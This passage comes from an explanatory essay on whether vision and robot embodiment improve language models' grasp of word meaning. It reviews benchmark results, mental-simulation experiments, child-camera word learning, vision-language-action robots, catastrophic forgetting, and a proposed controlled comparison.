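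Most of the items are multiple-choice questions. One asks which of four fruits has the roughest skin, and another asks whether people's elbows are higher than their hips when they stand with their hands behind their back. The questions contain only words, so text-trained models can attempt them too. Seven graduate students averaged 86%, and the best of 24 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69%. The table, calculated from Yang and colleagues' scores, shows how many percentage points four text-trained models gained when developers added vision.

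| Text-trained model | Vision model built on it | Gain on visual questions | Gain on the other senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 2.65 | 5.25 |
| Mistral-7B | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 4.50 | −1.88 |
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 1.85 | 1.12 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| Average | | 2.68 | 1.44 |

Over all the questions, the average gain was 2.32 points, which Yang and colleagues reasonably describe as no clear advantage. Vision helped more with visual questions than with the others, as the thesis predicts, but only by about 1.2 points. That difference also depends on which models are paired. Qwen2-7B was paired with a vision model that had extra training in following instructions, which Qwen2-7B lacks. If we instead use Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which has such training, that pair gains 5.90 points on visual questions and loses 3.63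 on the rest, and the average difference between the two kinds of question rises to about 3.4 points.

All the models did much worse on visual questions than on the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on the visual questions and 92% on the others, while people scored 85% and 88%. The vision models had the same weakness, and the highest visual score (61%) belonged to a text-only model, Qwen-Max, so learning only from text doesn't seem to explain the gap. The hardest visual questions require imagining a change, such as which way the opening of a 7 faces after someone turns it. Yang and colleagues point out that still images with captions capture mainly surface features, and a photograph of a 7 doesn't show it turning. Barsalou could say that people answer such questions by simulation, and that pictures alone don't give a model that ability. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer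 ones may be much better at reasoning through a rotation in words.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 1,120 of the questions, and its score on the rest rose from 58% to 79%, a far bigger gain than any pair got from vision. However, its score on questions comparing colours, such as whether burgundy is more purplish than red, rose from 57% to 100%, while people get only 66%. The model had probably learned how the researchers wrote their questions and answers. Fine-tuning barely changed the scores of three smaller Qwen models.

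In the other task, Yang and colleagues checked whether a model's vector for a word such as "small" was closer to the vector for "little" than to the one for "big". Training on text prediction tends to give opposites similar vectors, since a ball can be big or small in otherwise identical sentences. Most vision models did no better than their text-only counterparts. The exception was CLIP, which scored 75% on visual words, the highest of the 16 models in this task, but only 65% on the rest. CLIP learns by matching captions to pictures instead of predicting text, so its training rewards separating words that go with different pictures. But BERT, from 2018, had the best overall score, ahead of far more capable models, so the task is a poor guide to how well a model uses these words.

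Earlier comparisons had also disagreed. Yang and colleagues cite two studies from 2021, one in which multimodal models did better than BERT on concrete words and another, which Pavlick worked on, that found no significant advantage. Xu and colleagues found that models with vision improved most on scales linked to sight, but the models they compared differed in many ways besides vision.

### Signs of simulation in models without bodies

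*Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* (Jones, Bergen and Trott, 2024) tests multimodal models with sentence-and-picture experiments adapted from research on mental simulation in people. The main model tested, ImageBind, represents sentences, pictures and sounds as vectors in one shared space. If these vectors capture what a sentence implies, a sentence about an eagle in the sky should be closer to a picture of an eagle with its wings spread than to one of an eagle with its wings folded.

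ImageBind showed this effect for shape and colour, though the differences were tiny, about 0.01 in cosine similarity. It showed no effect for orientation, how large an object would look from the viewer's position, or how loud a sound would be. Jones and colleagues treat the missing effects as a difference from people. But for orientation, ImageBind now seems more similar to people than different, since the later study in 18 languages found no compelling effect in people either.

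ImageBind could distinguish the orientations, matching "The nail was horizontal" to the right picture, but it didn't place a sentence about hammering a nail into a wall closer to "The nail was horizontal" than to "The nail was vertical". Jones and colleagues also gave pairs of sentences like these to GPT-2, which has no access to pictures. ImageBind connected the implied shape with the explicit description, while GPT-2 showed no effect for any feature. The researchers see this as support for the view that sensory experience helps to ground language. The support is weak because the difference between the two models was not significant (p = 0.20). GPT-2 also learned to predict the next word, which does little to train it to summarise a whole sentence in a vector. Jones and colleagues got similar results from BERT, which has had some training in this, but both models are old.

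The positive result raises a problem for the experiments on people. ImageBind has never moved or handled anything, yet it produces a version of the effect that psychologists attributed to simulation. Jones and colleagues suggest that either the effect doesn't require simulation, or simulation consists roughly of matching sentences with pictures in a shared space. On the second reading, simulation requires sensory data but not a body.

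ImageBind doesn't fully explain the human effect, though. Its similarity scores predicted how fast people responded to pictures in the shape experiment, but people were still slower on mismatched pictures after the researchers controlled for those scores. In a further test, ViLT, which processes words and images together throughout, predicted people's response times for shape better than CLIP, which keeps them separate until the end. ViLT did so despite having learned from about 4 million captioned images, compared with CLIP's 400 million. ViLT's advantage over CLIP fits theories that language and perception share the same machinery, but BridgeTower, which mixes words and images partway through, did worse than both models.

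### Learning words from one child's view

Children learn to talk from far less language than these models receive, so vision might matter more when words are scarce. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and two colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network received about 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly from the child's parents. It learned to assign similar vectors to a frame and the words spoken at the time, and different vectors to frames and words that didn't match.

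The researchers then gave the network a word such as "ball" and four pictures. It chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they trained it with the frames and utterances shuffled, it did about as badly as guessing. With pictures of objects on plain backgrounds, many unlike anything in the child's home, the network trained on unshuffled data scored 35%. In 2025 Vong and Lake repeated the work with over 500 hours of video from three children and again found that networks could learn which words go with which objects.

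So a system with no body can learn what some words refer to by associating them with what a camera records. These are mainly words for visible things, like "ball" and "crib", and not words like "want". The child's body also contributed to the data. A toddler turns toward a ball, picks it up and holds it close, so the ball fills the frame just as a parent is likely to be naming it. Footage from a camera on a shelf would have been much less useful.

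This experiment didn't test whether vision improves on text, because a text-trained model can't choose among pictures. Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas made that comparison in 2024 by training models on different amounts of text, with and without images, and testing their knowledge of word meanings. Images rarely helped unless there was little text. Even then, some of the benefit disappeared when the models could also learn from which words occur together. In a second paper that year, the same researchers linked images to individual words instead of whole sentences, and the resulting models predicted text somewhat better than text-only ones. But such benefits are hard to get reliably. In the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on no more than 100 million words, no entry in the section for models with images beat the organisers' baseline.

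Vision could help a model learn words faster, or it could give the model an ability it can't get from text. Suppose a model with vision reaches 80% on a vocabulary test after 10 million words and a text-only model needs 100 million, but both eventually level off at 95%. Vision has then sped up learning without raising the final score. If the text-only model instead levels off at 85% however much it reads, vision has supplied something that text can't. Zhuang and colleagues' results look more like the first case, at least over the range they tested. That fits a mild causal reading of the embodiment thesis, on which children learn words efficiently because they can see and touch what people are talking about. It gives no reason to think a model trained on trillions of words still lacks what the child gained.

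### From sentences to movements

The embodiment thesis is about acting in the world as well as perceiving it, and vision models don't act. Google's PaLM-E (2023) was an early attempt to control a robot with a large language model. Its developers converted camera images and other sensor readings into vectors that a text-trained model could process alongside words. PaLM-E mostly wrote out the steps of a task, and separate programs carried them out.

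RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced later that year, also produced the movements. Its developers divided each component of an arm movement into 256 levels and represented each level by a token, so a language model could learn to write a movement as a short string of tokens. When someone asked for the extinct animal, the robot picked up a toy dinosaur, although extinction had never come up in its robot training. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor.

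Harnad considers the whole project of adding sensors after words incoherent, but RT-2's selection of the dinosaur is hard to reconcile with that view. RT-2 learned what "extinct" means from text and captioned images, and its developers connected that knowledge to a gripper afterwards. The tasks were simple, but the robot did use a verbal description to pick out an object in front of it.

However, RT-2's developers found that it learned no new movements from the web. It could apply the movements in its robot data to new objects and instructions, but training on text about how to tie a knot didn't enable it to tie one.

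Systems like RT-2 are now called vision-language-action models. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it to imitate recordings of robots at work (*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, 2026). At each moment, the model receives an instruction, camera images and the robot's joint positions, and predicts the next few movements. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced its first Gemini Robotics model, it said the robot could use Gemini's general knowledge to carry out tasks it had not been trained on.

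Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a system that controls a humanoid robot from its feet to its fingertips. When told to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf, the robot walks to a table, picks up the can and carries it over. One model talks to people, plans the steps and tracks progress, while a separate action model moves the limbs. The system resembles the robot in Searle's reply more than it resembles a person, because the part that handles conversation doesn't control the fingers. A smaller version can adapt to a new two-armed robot, even one with a very different shape, after a few hours and usually with fewer than 200 examples. Lakoff and Johnson would expect a different body to bring different concepts. Researchers could test this by checking whether the model's representations of words such as "reach" change when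 it adapts to different arms.

Google DeepMind's newest robot model is from November 2026, and Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presents it as an advance in dexterity and reliability. A Chinese news report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gives its success rates alongside those of an earlier model:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
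| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

The robot also sorted car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, though 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company hasn't disclosed the number of trials.

A current language model can explain how to sweep rubbish into a dustpan, but a robot built on such a model still fails almost half the time. Kanishka Rao, an engineer at Google DeepMind, contrasts robots that do backflips with robots that cook eggs. In *Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots*, Rogers quotes him as saying that handling objects "requires you to understand the world". In one sense it does, since the robot has to allow for how the bristles bend and the dust scatters. But this is practical skill, and people also understand descriptions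 of things they can't do. Someone who has never managed to juggle knows what "juggle" means. The robots' failures show that text is a poor source of motor skill, but they don't show that it is a poor source of meaning.

### What robot training does to language

The thesis predicts that a model should get better at language, especially the language of action, once it has a body. Researchers working on vision-language-action models have instead had to deal with models losing abilities they already had. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that further training on robot recordings alone lowered the POPE score of Qwen3-VL, a model that can discuss pictures, from 88.87% to 0.04%. POPE is a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture.

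A model that answered such questions at random would score about 50%. A score near zero therefore suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, and some of its knowledge of pictures may have survived. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task overwrites the numbers that the model needed for other tasks. This forgetting isn't evidence that having a body harms understanding, because people learn physical skills without losing their language.

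Researchers disagree about how well the remedies work. In *TwinBrainVLA*'s tests, training on equal amounts of robot data and questions about pictures didn't prevent the loss, whereas *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) describes this kind of mixed training as effective. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the robot's movements in ordinary words, so that the new data look more like what the model already knows and training has to change less of it. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) proposes merging the trained robot model with the original one. Using a larger model may also help, since PaLM-E's smallest version lost about 87% of its performance at producing language and its largest lost about 4%.

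Robot data can also weaken the connection between words and actions. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* points out that one recording contains many camera frames but only one instruction. If every recording with a cup beside a sink has the instruction to put the cup in the sink, the model can ignore the words and still predict the movements perfectly from the picture. It would then put the cup in the sink even when asked to fill it. Learning to act improves a model's understanding of language only if the model needs the language to choose the right action.

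### A comparison that would isolate the senses and the body

None of these comparisons separates the effect of seeing or acting from the other changes that come with it. A vision model usually has extra components and training. It is also trained on millions of captions, which describe colours and shapes more often than ordinary text does, so it might improve at visual words from the captions alone. Forgetting, however, could hide a real benefit. Jones and colleagues call for work that holds the training data and the number of adjustable values constant.

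A fair test would train several models from scratch with the same design, the same number of training steps and exactly the same words, captions included:

| Model | What it receives besides the words | Whether it controls a body |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | No |
| B | The picture that belongs to each caption | No |
| C | The same pictures, shuffled among the captions | No |
| D | Camera images and touch readings from a robot | Yes |
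| E | A recording of everything D receives | No |

B and C process the same amount of visual data, so any advantage of B over C must come from pairing pictures with the right words. Comparing C with A shows whether shuffled pictures do harm. D and E receive the same words and sensations at the same moments, but only D's choices affect what comes next. Richard Held and Alan Hein ran a similar experiment with kittens in 1963. One kitten walked around a small carousel while another rode in a basket and saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked learned to guide their movements by sight.

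Researchers would then test all five models on text alone, with words sorted in advance by how strongly people link them to sight or movement. For vision, the important figure is

(B − C on visual words) − (B − C on other words)

If pictures raised scores by 6 points on words like "crimson" and 5 points on words like "mortgage", the difference would be 1 point, and most of the benefit would have nothing to do with seeing what the words describe. Comparing D and E in the same way, using words for actions, would measure the effect of having a body. Repeating the test with models trained on 10 million, 100 million and a billion words would show whether any advantage shrinks as the amount of text grows. B and C are feasible at these sizes. D is much harder, since a robot would need years to hear even 10 million words while doing something relevant to them, so researchers would probably have to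 use a simulated body.

### Why a robot would not satisfy an enactivist

An enactivist could accept the design of this test and still deny that D has anything that A lacks. Enactivists argue that words have meaning only for a living body that must keep itself alive. A robot with a flat battery can be stored for a year and resume where it stopped once it is recharged, but an animal dies if it stops maintaining itself for long.

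This objection applies whatever the results. If D did no better than E, the enactivist could say that neither was a candidate for understanding. If D did much better, the enactivist could attribute the improvement to useful data about how objects move. Testing enactivism itself would require an artificial system that must repair and sustain its own body to continue existing, and a matched system that acts the same way but has nothing at stake.
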